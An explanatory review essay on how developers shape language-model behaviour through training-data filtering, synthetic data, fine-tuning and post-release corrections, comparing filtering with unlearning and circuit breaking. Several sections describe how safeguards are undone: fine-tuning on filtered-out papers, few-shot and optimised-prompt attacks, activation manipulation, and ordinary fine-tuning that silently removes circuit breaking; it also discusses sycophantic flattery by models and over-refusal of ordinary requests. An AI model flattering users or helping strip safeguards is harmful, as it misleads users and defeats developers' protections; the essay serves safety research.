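# Shaping AI behaviour before and after release: data filtering, synthetic data and later correction

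## What can a developer change before release, and what after?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from written rules. In training, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions fit a large body of text. A developer can change the model's behaviour by changing what it trains on, or by correcting it once people are using it. The first approach includes data filtering, which means removing chosen documents before training starts, and adding synthetic documents, which another language model writes for the training set. Post-release correction covers any later change to the model's behaviour, such as rewording its instructions or returning to an earlier version.

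### From raw text to a finished model

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data and code for every stage of its development. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how they built the larger version, which has 32 billion weights.

The team first gathered web pages, academic PDFs, code and other material, then removed duplicates, leaving a pool of about nine trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). From that pool they drew a training mix of about six trillion tokens. Developers filter data at this stage, while they can still search the documents and delete them.

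Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Over the whole corpus, this lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens. The objective does not distinguish between wanted and unwanted facts, so a model learns virology in the same way it learns cooking.

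Midtraining keeps the pretraining objective but switches to more carefully chosen data. For Olmo 3, this meant 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code, question answering and instructions, then another 100 billion that included many long documents. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than the first and longer than the second.

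Post-training turns the result into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the existing model further on a comparatively small dataset of example requests with good answers. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this step as shaping how a model responds more than adding new ability. Preference training then uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, to make the better kind more likely. As *Beyond Static Models* (2026) explains, some developers first train a separate reward model to score answers as people would, while direct preference optimisation, the method Olmo 3 used, learns from the pairs without one. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a person, a program or another model scores them. Training favours answers that score well, with the aim of maximising the expected reward E[R(x)], where R(x) is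 the score for a text x that the model produces. By this point, the developer shapes the model mainly by choosing R rather than by choosing text.

The stages of training differ greatly in size. Olmo 3 took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. Pretraining took roughly 44 of those days, midtraining a day and a half, and post-training about nine. Because a full-scale run is so hard to repeat, developers try to settle its details beforehand on small models. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University describes doing this in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest model in that family was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion in midtraining. Its pretraining data included about ten trillion synthetic tokens, many of them for reasoning, mathematics and code. Writing synthetic text to make a model safer would therefore be a new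 use for a kind of data that developers already rely on.

### Release, and what remains adjustable

People rarely use a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. The developer can change much of what surrounds the models for as long as it runs the system.

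*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways of steering a model by whether they act on the input, the weights, the internal state or the generation of the output. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, acts on the input. A steering vector acts on the internal state. It is a direction that the developer adds to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text, to push its behaviour one way. Two other tools do not modify the model. A safeguard classifier is a separate model or probe that checks inputs, outputs or activations and blocks harmful exchanges. Rollback replaces the released version with an earlier one.

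*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adds blunter measures, such as blocking particular users, capping requests per hour, or shutting the model down. Most of these limit who can reach a behaviour and how often, without changing the behaviour itself.

A developer can also train a released model further. After the first release of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days, without changing the corpus, and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

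### Why some changes cannot wait

Deleting a document from the corpus after pretraining does not change the model. The document has already contributed to many small adjustments of the weights, mixed in with those from every other text, and there is no practical way to subtract its share. To get the model that the smaller corpus would have produced, the developer has to return to a copy saved before the document first appeared in training and train again from there. If the unwanted material is scattered through the whole corpus, that means starting over. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers may discover bad filtering only at the end of a long training run.

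Synthetic documents also have to be ready before the training run they are meant to affect, but that run can be shorter than pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues studied synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems, and one of their variants added the texts only during midtraining. A developer can do that with a base model it already has. Filtering can't be postponed in the same way, because leaving virology out of midtraining doesn't remove what the model learned about it in pretraining. The closest substitute at that stage is unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge a model already has.

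Fine-tuning is possible on both sides of release. The procedure that gives a model its manners in the first place can change them a month after launch, as the extended Olmo run illustrates. So the release date is not a very good place to draw the line between the two approaches. A better question is whether a change requires the developer to repeat the large training run. Corpus filtering does, if the model already exists. Pretraining on synthetic documents does too, unless a later and smaller stage will serve. Prompts, classifiers, steering, rollback and fine-tuning do not. (A fault in one model can of course guide the filtering of the next model's corpus, but that does nothing for people still using the first.)

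### Knowledge and conduct

Whether a late correction is good enough depends on whether the problem is in the model's knowledge or its conduct. Knowledge means the facts and skills a model has, and conduct means how it tends to act, such as flattering, deceiving or refusing. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, draws nearly the same distinction. Capability limitation tries to keep a model from having dangerous abilities, and behavioural alignment tries to keep it from using the ones it has.

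Some risks come from what a model knows. A model that has read enough about viruses, for example, could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The developer can train it to refuse such requests, and to an ordinary user it may then look just like a model that never learned the material. But the information is still in the model, so a cleverly worded request may get it out. If the model had never learned it, someone would have to supply the missing facts, for instance by pasting in a paper or connecting a search tool. Deciding what to remove is also difficult because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, the same knowledge of pathogens helps with vaccines.

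Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, is a problem of conduct. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku whose last line is a syllable too long, and the model calls the poem lovely without mentioning the metre. More facts about haiku would probably not help. The report attributes the habit to training on human approval. People's ratings are an imperfect guide to good answers, and a model trained to earn high ratings can learn to pander. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and outside testers found the updated model excessively sycophantic. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI responded by going back to an earlier version.

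Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and filtering seems to suit broad fields of knowledge better than narrow habits. This gives some support to using filtering for the biology and later correction for the flattery. But that division assumes that pretraining teaches a model almost nothing about how to behave and leaves this to post-training, which Tice and colleagues dispute. They argue that a model also learns from its corpus how AI systems are supposed to behave, and carries those expectations into its later role as an assistant. If they are right, the corpus matters for both examples.

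### Open and closed weights

Correction after release also depends on who holds the model. Users reach a closed-weight model only through the developer's servers, so a fix made there can reach everyone. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's parameters later but cannot take them back. The developer can publish a repaired version, but it helps only those who install it.

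OpenAI could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update because the model ran on its own servers. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer can ship a classifier and a recommended system prompt with the weights, and careful users may keep them, but anyone who runs a copy can switch them off. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limit their whole scheme to models behind an interface that the developer controls. For open models, developers must rely on the safeguards already in the weights at release, which other people can try to train away.

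In practice, the distinction between open-weight and closed-weight models is not always clear. A company can run its own filtered service on a model whose weights it has also released. It can also release a model in stages. Z.AI, which helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then gave wider access through its own servers, and released the weights last. Every late correction remained available until that last step. Some closed-weight developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which gives customers a limited way to undo safeguards.

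The table shows what each method could try to do about the two faults. It says nothing about how well any of them works.

| Method | Latest point of use | Dangerous biology | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before the run it affects | Leave out texts on the subject | Leave out texts that model flattery, if anyone can identify them |
| Synthetic documents | Before pretraining or midtraining | Describe AI systems that decline to help | Describe AI systems that give candid answers |
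| Fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | Before or after release | Teach refusal | Reward candour over agreement |
| Unlearning | Before or after release | Suppress the knowledge itself | Little obvious use |
| System prompt | Any time, on the developer's servers | Tell the model to decline | Tell the model to be frank |
| Steering vector | Any time, on the developer's servers | Push towards refusal | Push away from agreement |
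| Safeguard classifier | Any time, on the developer's servers | Block the exchange | Flag the reply, though blocking it leaves the user with no answer |
| Rollback | After release, on the developer's servers | Helps only if the older version knew less | Restores the version from before the fault |

### What to measure

The first consideration is effect, or how much of the fault goes away. For biology, measuring this takes two kinds of test. Exam questions test what a model knows. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that a model complies with, also depends on whether the model refuses, so a model could have a low rate while its knowledge remained intact. For flattery, a tester can count how often a model praises poor work or gives way when a user insists on something false.

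Side effects are the useful abilities and behaviours lost when a developer removes a fault. A filter that removes too much biology from the training data makes the assistant less useful to medical researchers. Excessive refusal training can make a model turn away ordinary health questions, and a model trained too hard against flattery might start finding fault with good work.

Durability means slightly different things for open-weight and closed-weight models. For an open-weight model, the main concern is tamper resistance, meaning how much further training it takes to undo a safeguard built into the weights. Developers of closed-weight models worry more about adversarial prompts, and about their own next update bringing the old behaviour back.

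A developer can replace a system prompt in an afternoon, while pretraining takes weeks or months. A comparison of methods should also include the computing power they use after release, because a classifier that reads each exchange adds to the computation in every conversation.

Finally, filtering and later correction differ in how much the developer must foresee. Developers can filter a corpus only for dangers they have identified before training begins. That is feasible for weapons biology, which specialists already regard as dangerous, but much harder for a fault that nobody has met yet. O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons to expect such faults. Tests before release cannot cover every use of a general-purpose model. Some problems arise only when a model interacts with other systems or faces determined attackers, and new tools and prompting techniques can make a released model more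 capable than the one its developer tested. Correction after release requires less prediction but more preparation. The developer needs monitoring that will detect the fault, people with the authority to act on it, and fallback arrangements for customers who have built products on the model.

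## What does filtering the training corpus remove, and what does it leave?

To keep a model from learning about a subject, a developer has to find and remove the texts that cover it. A pretraining corpus may hold hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so the developer has to use a program to filter them. The program will delete some harmless documents and miss some dangerous ones, and the developer has to choose which mistake to risk more.

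Developers also differ in what they try to remove. The filtering described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and Beam's developers plan to add filters for individual harms later. For AI models that work on genes and proteins instead of language, filtering is the usual safeguard. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Genomes generally come labelled by species, whereas most of the work in filtering web pages goes into labelling which ones are dangerous.

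### How a filter is built and scored

*Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one filter in unusual detail. The filter was meant to remove text that teaches biology relevant to weapons from a web corpus of about 410 million documents. (Kyle O'Brien is not the O'Brien of *Deployment corrections*.)

The team's first labelled examples were research papers already sorted for WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. Of these papers, 24,453 were on risky subjects and 66,360 were on general biology. On the web, the same knowledge might appear in a lecture transcript or an exam, so the team had a language model rewrite papers in those forms. They also added web pages that a larger model had labelled.

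The finished filter has two stages. The first is a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from the risky papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the corpus. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model trained on the labelled examples to estimate the probability that a document is dangerous. The filter deletes every document that scores above a threshold chosen by the developer. It deleted about 5% of the documents meant for midtraining at a threshold of 0.0105, and 2% at a threshold of 0.5.

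Lowering a filter's threshold catches more dangerous documents but also deletes more harmless ones. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents, of which 100 are dangerous. With a high threshold, the filter deletes 150 documents, 90 of them dangerous. Its recall, the share of dangerous documents that it catches, is 90/100, or 90%. Its precision, the share of deleted documents that are dangerous, is 90/150, or 60%. With a lower threshold, the filter deletes 500 documents, 98 of them dangerous, so recall rises to 98% while precision drops to 98/500, or about 20%. The filter now catches eight more dangerous documents and deletes 342 more harmless ones.

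Researchers often combine precision P and recall R into a single F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which is 1 for a perfect classifier. In the example, F1 falls from 0.72 to 0.33 when the threshold drops. A developer worried about weapons might still prefer the lower threshold, because it leaves two dangerous documents in the corpus instead of ten and keeps 96% of the harmless ones. F1 doesn't reflect how much worse one kind of mistake may be than the other.

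The real term list made a similar trade. Used alone, it had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58% on a test set of papers and rewritten papers. Adding web pages to the test brought precision down to 44%. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", so it is easy to imagine harmless pages that contain two of them. On the open web its precision may be lower still, since more than a third of the test documents were dangerous and the real share is surely much smaller. (On the other hand, the harmless web pages in the test were ones that the list had already flagged, which made them harder than average.)

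Recent work casts doubt on whether developers can lose that much harmless text without making their models worse. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filters that discard low-quality pages when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce. They found that large models with enough training benefited even from text that developers normally throw away. Nobody has shown that this holds for safety filters, but it suggests that every careless deletion does some harm to a large developer's model.

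### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report how they chose a classifier and what happened when they trained models on the filtered text in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*.

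The method that needed the least compute counted the names of dangerous substances and similar terms in a document. FastText, which needed slightly more, learned which words and word pairs were typical of harmful text. Another method compared two language models, one of them specialised in weapons text, and flagged a document if the specialised model predicted it much better than the ordinary one did. The remaining methods used a written description of forbidden content. One used a small model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Another gave the description to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, and asked it to judge the document.

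They had no labelled documents to test these on, so they had Claude write some. The harmless documents answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones, which answered WMDP questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best as a judge, with an F1 score of 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94. Running Sonnet over an entire corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the small model for the full scan and tried Sonnet as a second check on the flagged documents.

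The second check made the filter worse. Models trained on the doubly checked corpus scored slightly higher on the weapons test than models trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents they used to measure the F1 scores. This is a good reason to be wary of any filter evaluated only by its classifier score. The team also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched the target, but this checks only the filter's precision. To find out what the filter missed, the team would have to read the documents it let through.

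Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. To keep the comparison fair, the team replaced the deleted documents with others from a larger pool, so both models trained on the same number. They found no significant drop on general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology, but the mathematics results were too noisy to support a firm conclusion. When they made the filter more aggressive, performance on ordinary chemistry and biology fell most.

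The filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's small advantage, so filtering alone gave little protection. But the unfiltered model scored so low that the test had little room to show an effect. Chen and colleagues also left open how much of the missing knowledge an attacker could restore by fine-tuning the model or putting documents in the prompt.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

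Deleting a whole document throws away harmless text when only a sentence or two is dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried deleting only the dangerous passages. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a stand-in for weapons biology and the rest of biology as the neighbouring field that the models should still learn.

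In one corpus of educational web pages, about 77% of the documents contained medical tokens. An article on hydroponic farming, for instance, mentions E. coli and salmonella in passing. A document classifier flagged 18% of the corpus as medical, but about half of the tokens in those documents were about something else. A filter that keeps or removes whole documents therefore has to discard a lot of harmless text or leave in a lot of medical text.

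Labelling individual tokens is harder than labelling documents. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which people can describe in words. They had Claude models describe the features of an existing model, Gemma 2 9B, and kept about 600 related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded strongly to it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would count and not only "catheter".

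Running this over an entire corpus would have been far too expensive, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. It reads each passage in both directions, because only context shows whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web pages.

They then compared two ways of filtering tokens. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens out of the pretraining objective, so the model is not trained to predict them, but they still serve as context for the words that follow. Removal replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so it can't serve as context either.

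The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Rathi and Radford measured the damage to medical knowledge by working out how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical papers equally badly. At the largest size, the model trained with removal did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power, a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30 times. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

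The 7,000 figure is easy to overinterpret because it measures how well a model predicts medical text, the same task that token filtering keeps the model from training on. Rathi and Radford point out that this favours their method. In their other tests, the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, lost a little in biology and lost nothing noticeable in other subjects. On common health questions, models with token filtering were right at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, according to Claude Sonnet 4, which graded the answers. One of them described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Document filtering did less damage to these answers, though it also brought medical exam scores down to near chance.

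Filtering also had to start early. In models with up to 521 million weights, starting loss masking 40% of the way through training made it roughly ten times less effective.

To compare filtering with unlearning, Rathi and Radford applied RMU, one of the stronger unlearning methods, to unfiltered models. RMU trains a model to produce random activations on the unwanted subject while keeping its normal activations elsewhere. They then fine-tuned every model on medical text until it matched the unfiltered baseline. At 1.8 billion weights, the token-removal model needed 13 times as much text to catch up as the RMU model. The RMU model had performed far worse at the outset, with about three times the loss of the token-removal model, but most of that excess loss disappeared after a few steps of training. O'Brien and colleagues also found filtering more durable than later safeguards in models with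 6.9 billion weights.

### Bad labels and bigger models

Real filters will have worse labels than these. Experts may disagree about which virology is dangerous, and a classifier for it may never become very accurate. Rathi and Radford simulated worse labels by flipping some at random. Their best classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. A small increase from there made filtering much less effective, but further increases had less and less effect.

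A developer can partly make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold. This removes nearly all of the medical text along with a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left. In the experiments, more aggressive filtering gave larger models a better trade-off between losing medical knowledge and keeping general ability, although every model lost some general ability.

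Crude labels also harmed token classifiers less than document classifiers. When Rathi and Radford labelled whole sentences or documents and gave every token in them the same label, the resulting filter was only slightly worse. In another test, they trained stronger classifiers on labels produced by weaker ones. The stronger token classifier outperformed the weaker one that had labelled its data, but the stronger document classifier did worse than the one that had labelled its data. These results are encouraging for subjects where good labels are scarce.

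Filtering may not keep getting more effective as models grow. A large model can learn general biology from the little biology text an aggressive filter leaves, so it might also learn something dangerous from the few documents the filter misses. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse at larger sizes, and their largest model is tiny by current standards. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether more capable models will need more extensive filtering. They also ask whether a model could work out a dangerous skill from texts that are all harmless, in which case even a perfect classifier wouldn't be enough.

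### Can a model refuse what it doesn't know?

A model without medical knowledge will still get medical questions, and the developer would like it to decline them rather than make up answers. Filtering seems likely to make this harder, since a model that has never seen a subject may fail to recognise it.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. Loss masking produced no such gain. The model trained with document filtering did worst, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The table shows these results alongside those of the fine-tuning attack.

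| Filter | Medical text needed to undo it, compared with RMU | Refusal of health questions | Refusal of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | 1.5 times as much | Only a little more often than ordinary requests | Frequent |
| Tokens, loss masking | 3 times as much | Slightly below the unfiltered model | No notable increase |
| Tokens, removal | 13 times as much | About twice the unfiltered model | No notable increase |

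Document filtering's poor results depend partly on how the models refuse. When the models only had to produce a single special refusal token instead of a sentence, the model trained with document filtering mostly did not refuse ordinary requests. Removal had a clear advantage with both forms of refusal.

Rathi and Radford think the model learns to distinguish material it has been trained on from material it has not, which is enough to refuse a whole subject without understanding medicine. To check this, they tested whether the activations of small models distinguished medical text from other text, and neurology from infectious disease. Token filtering hardly affected performance on the broad distinction but made it clearly worse on the narrow one.

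Filtering seems to weaken a model's ability to make distinctions within the filtered field, which is a real limitation for dangerous biology. A developer who filters out all of virology might get a model that reliably refuses virology questions, including a vaccine researcher's. To refuse only questions about making a virus more dangerous, the model has to tell them apart from other virology questions. The problem would be worse in computer security, where attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. Casper and colleagues list computer security among the areas where nobody yet knows how well filtering can work.

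### When toxic text makes a model easier to correct

Developers were removing insults and hate speech from their corpora, hoping for a politer model, long before anyone filtered out material about weapons. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that removing such language can backfire when the developer later corrects the model's behaviour.

Their argument starts from how a model stores concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space, and because a model has more concepts than dimensions, some of these directions have to overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept i, whose direction is the unit vector vᵢ, as the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j. A value of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it is the same as another or exactly opposite to it. A steering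 vector that pushes the model away from a heavily entangled concept will also disturb at least one other concept.

The researchers first tested the idea on a toy model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. The average entanglement for N features in M dimensions is at least √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)), which here is about 0.43. The trained models averaged around 0.8. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and the difference shrank as the researchers added more examples of them. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen very little toxic text will not separate toxicity well from other concepts.

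Next they trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, which made up between 0 and 25% of the corpus. They then tried several corrections and used an automatic scorer to rate the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% forum text, using prompts from Toxigen, a collection of statements about demographic groups.

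| Correction | Toxicity, clean corpus | Toxicity, 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without correction, the model trained with forum text was more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic after each of the corrections. Strong steering raised the model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, so the toxicity score of 2.6 in the table makes strong steering look better than it is. A fairer comparison is between weak steering of the forum-trained model and medium steering of the clean one. The forum-trained model had both lower toxicity (16.3 against 28.3) and lower loss (2.65 against 2.72). With more than 10% forum text, toxicity under steering began to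 rise again.

Other parts of the evidence are weaker. The forum text improved supervised fine-tuning by less than two points. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 adversarial prompts. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the forum-trained model and 46% against the clean one, a difference of 15 prompts that could easily be chance. The models were also very small, trained on about 20 to 26 billion tokens.

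The advantage also depends on the correction staying in place. Anyone who downloads the forum-trained model and runs it without the steering vector gets the most toxic version in the table. The clean corpus may still be the better choice for an open-weight developer, unless the correction is in the weights and hard to train away.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found a similar problem with a different filter. Two classifiers scored each web page from 0 for harmless to 5 for the most harmful, and the higher score counted, so that fewer harmful pages would be missed. They then trained one model with 1.7 billion weights on the raw text and another only on pages that scored 0. Both went through the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusal.

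Maini and colleagues compared a model trained on raw text with one trained on filtered text, after training both further on school mathematics problems. Such training is harmless in itself but often makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The model trained on raw text had complied with almost no harmful requests before this step. Afterwards, attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time against it and 43.8% of the time against the filtered model. The researchers' explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Rewriting harmful pages worked better than deleting them.

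The difference of five percentage points is modest, and the filter was very broad. It kept only pages with a score of 0. This also removed serious writing about crime, war or racism that might teach a model why people object to such things. The result is stronger evidence against removing all uncomfortable material than against removing only the worst pages.

### Why knowledge and conduct respond differently

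Filtering worked well against medicine and weapons biology but badly against toxicity and compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is whether the behaviour requires precise scientific knowledge. Such knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, and a model that hasn't seen them can't easily produce the facts. But a model can learn an insulting tone, or a willingness to go along with a request, from many ordinary texts or from a few examples in a prompt.

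They proposed this as a hypothesis and tested part of it on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on filtered text and one not. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning attacks. It was considerably more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, in which the attacker fills the prompt with examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. These results fit the hypothesis fairly well, though two small models are limited evidence. Rathi and Radford's experiment with flipped labels also fits. Their filter did noticeably worse when it missed slightly more medical passages, as we would expect if medical knowledge comes from relatively few passages.

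Their model with token removal knew almost no medicine, yet it was the best at refusing medical questions. This result is harder to explain, because refusing is a form of conduct, and Li and colleagues' argument suggests that a model needs to know a subject well to handle it properly.

The findings may differ because medicine is easier for a model to recognise than toxic text. Medicine has its own vocabulary, and a model trained without medical text can treat the unfamiliar words as a signal to refuse. Toxic text offers no such signal, because people mostly write insults with words that also occur in harmless sentences. Rathi and Radford make this point, and it does not contradict the hypothesis. A model can still behave well on a filtered subject, provided the developer trains that behaviour afterwards and the subject is easy to recognise.

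But a lack of medical knowledge alone can't explain the improvement, because loss masking and document filtering also took away that knowledge and neither made refusal training work better. Token removal probably helps because it separates familiar text from unfamiliar text more cleanly. With masking, medical words still appear as context, and with document filtering they remain in the many pages that are only partly medical. If this explanation is right, a model trained with token removal might also refuse harmless questions on other subjects that were rare in its corpus. The ordinary requests in the experiment would probably not have revealed this.

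Filtering for conduct is also difficult because the texts that cause unwanted conduct may look harmless. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning it acts against its developer's intentions.

None of these experiments filtered a corpus for flattery, but they give little reason to think it would work. Flattery can use the same words as honest praise, so to tell whether "What a lovely poem" is sycophantic, a classifier would have to judge the poem as well. Even if the filter were perfect, the model could still learn to flatter in post-training. And if Li and colleagues' findings on toxicity carry over, a model that had seen very little flattery might be harder to steer away from it.

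## How hard is it to restore knowledge that a model was made to lack?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on the texts that its developer filtered out, so filtering can only make the missing knowledge slow or expensive to restore. The same is true of unlearning. Researchers can compare the two by giving models treated with each method the same further training and measuring how long they take to match an untreated model.

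### How unlearning and circuit breaking work

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes its activations to the next. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Rathi and Radford compared with filtering, works on one of these layers. The developer first picks a random direction u. Training then minimises

‖h(x) − cu‖² + α‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖²

where h(x) is the layer's activation for a text x on the unwanted subject, h(y) is its activation for an ordinary text y, and h₀(y) is what the original model computed for the same ordinary text. The first term pushes the unwanted subject towards a meaningless point, with c setting how far out that point lies. The second term keeps everything else where it was, and α sets how much that matters.

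O'Brien and colleagues mainly compared their filter with a similar method, circuit breaking, because earlier tests had found it the hardest such method to undo. Circuit breaking adds small trainable matrices, called adapters, at several layers (six of 32 in their models). The adapters leave the activations alone on ordinary text, but on harmful text they turn them at right angles to their original direction, so that later layers can't get the usual information from them.

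The team also tried a version with latent adversarial training. During training, a second algorithm repeatedly alters the model's activations to bring out the unwanted answers as strongly as possible, and the training penalises those answers. The aim is to suppress knowledge that ordinary prompts wouldn't reveal.

RMU and circuit breaking both start from a model that has already learned the subject. They disrupt its use of that knowledge, but how much of the knowledge either method destroys is an open question.

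### Near-equal results before tampering

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. They trained one on the unfiltered corpus. For another, the "strong filter" deleted every document that the term list flagged, between 8% and 9% of the total, without using the classifier. The "weak filter" did the same in pretraining but used both the term list and the classifier in midtraining. The team then applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, with and without latent adversarial training.

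They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions, but the original set was a poor test. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when given only the answers, without the question. The team removed the 405 questions that all three got right this way. They also made a harder version that gives the model one answer at a time. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable as its choice.

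| Training corpus | Multiple choice, guessable questions removed | Answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Random guessing would score 25% on both biology tests. Filtering removed nearly all of the model's advantage over chance when it had to judge each answer separately, but only about half on multiple choice. Some of what remained may be skill at guessing, since discarding the 405 questions that were easiest to guess wouldn't have eliminated every clue to the right answers.

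A filtered model could also score poorly because its corpus contained fewer exam questions. To check, the team trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on about 99,000 multiple-choice items, after removing any that their term list flagged. Both models improved by about two points on the biology test, so the gap between them stayed the same. The filtered model's lower score therefore seems to reflect missing knowledge.

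Circuit breaking did about as well as filtering at this stage. It scored slightly better on multiple choice and slightly worse when the testers took each answer separately. Neither method did much harm to general ability. Against attacks through the prompt, circuit breaking held up better when the prompt included sample questions with their answers, while filtering held up better on average when an algorithm had optimised the prompt to draw out the knowledge. These results alone would have given a developer little reason to retrain a model from scratch.

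### The gap after further training

The team then trained every model further on papers about the risky subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The circuit-broken models returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training. The filtered models also improved, but O'Brien and colleagues report that they still ended noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. The team reports that filtering withstood more than ten times as much training as the late methods. None of the ten earlier studies they list had tested a safeguard for more than 3,000 steps.

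In one of the tampering tests, filtering protected the multiple-choice answers less well than circuit breaking with latent adversarial training. In this test, the researchers manipulated activations directly instead of changing the weights. The same manipulation had little effect on the filtered models when the researchers scored each answer separately, so it may have improved the models' guessing more than their knowledge of biology.

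A more telling experiment repeated the training with Wikipedia articles instead of the biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not change. The circuit-broken model can have learned very little of the dangerous biology from these articles, so it must have had that knowledge all along. A company that downloads a circuit-broken model and trains it on its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard without noticing.

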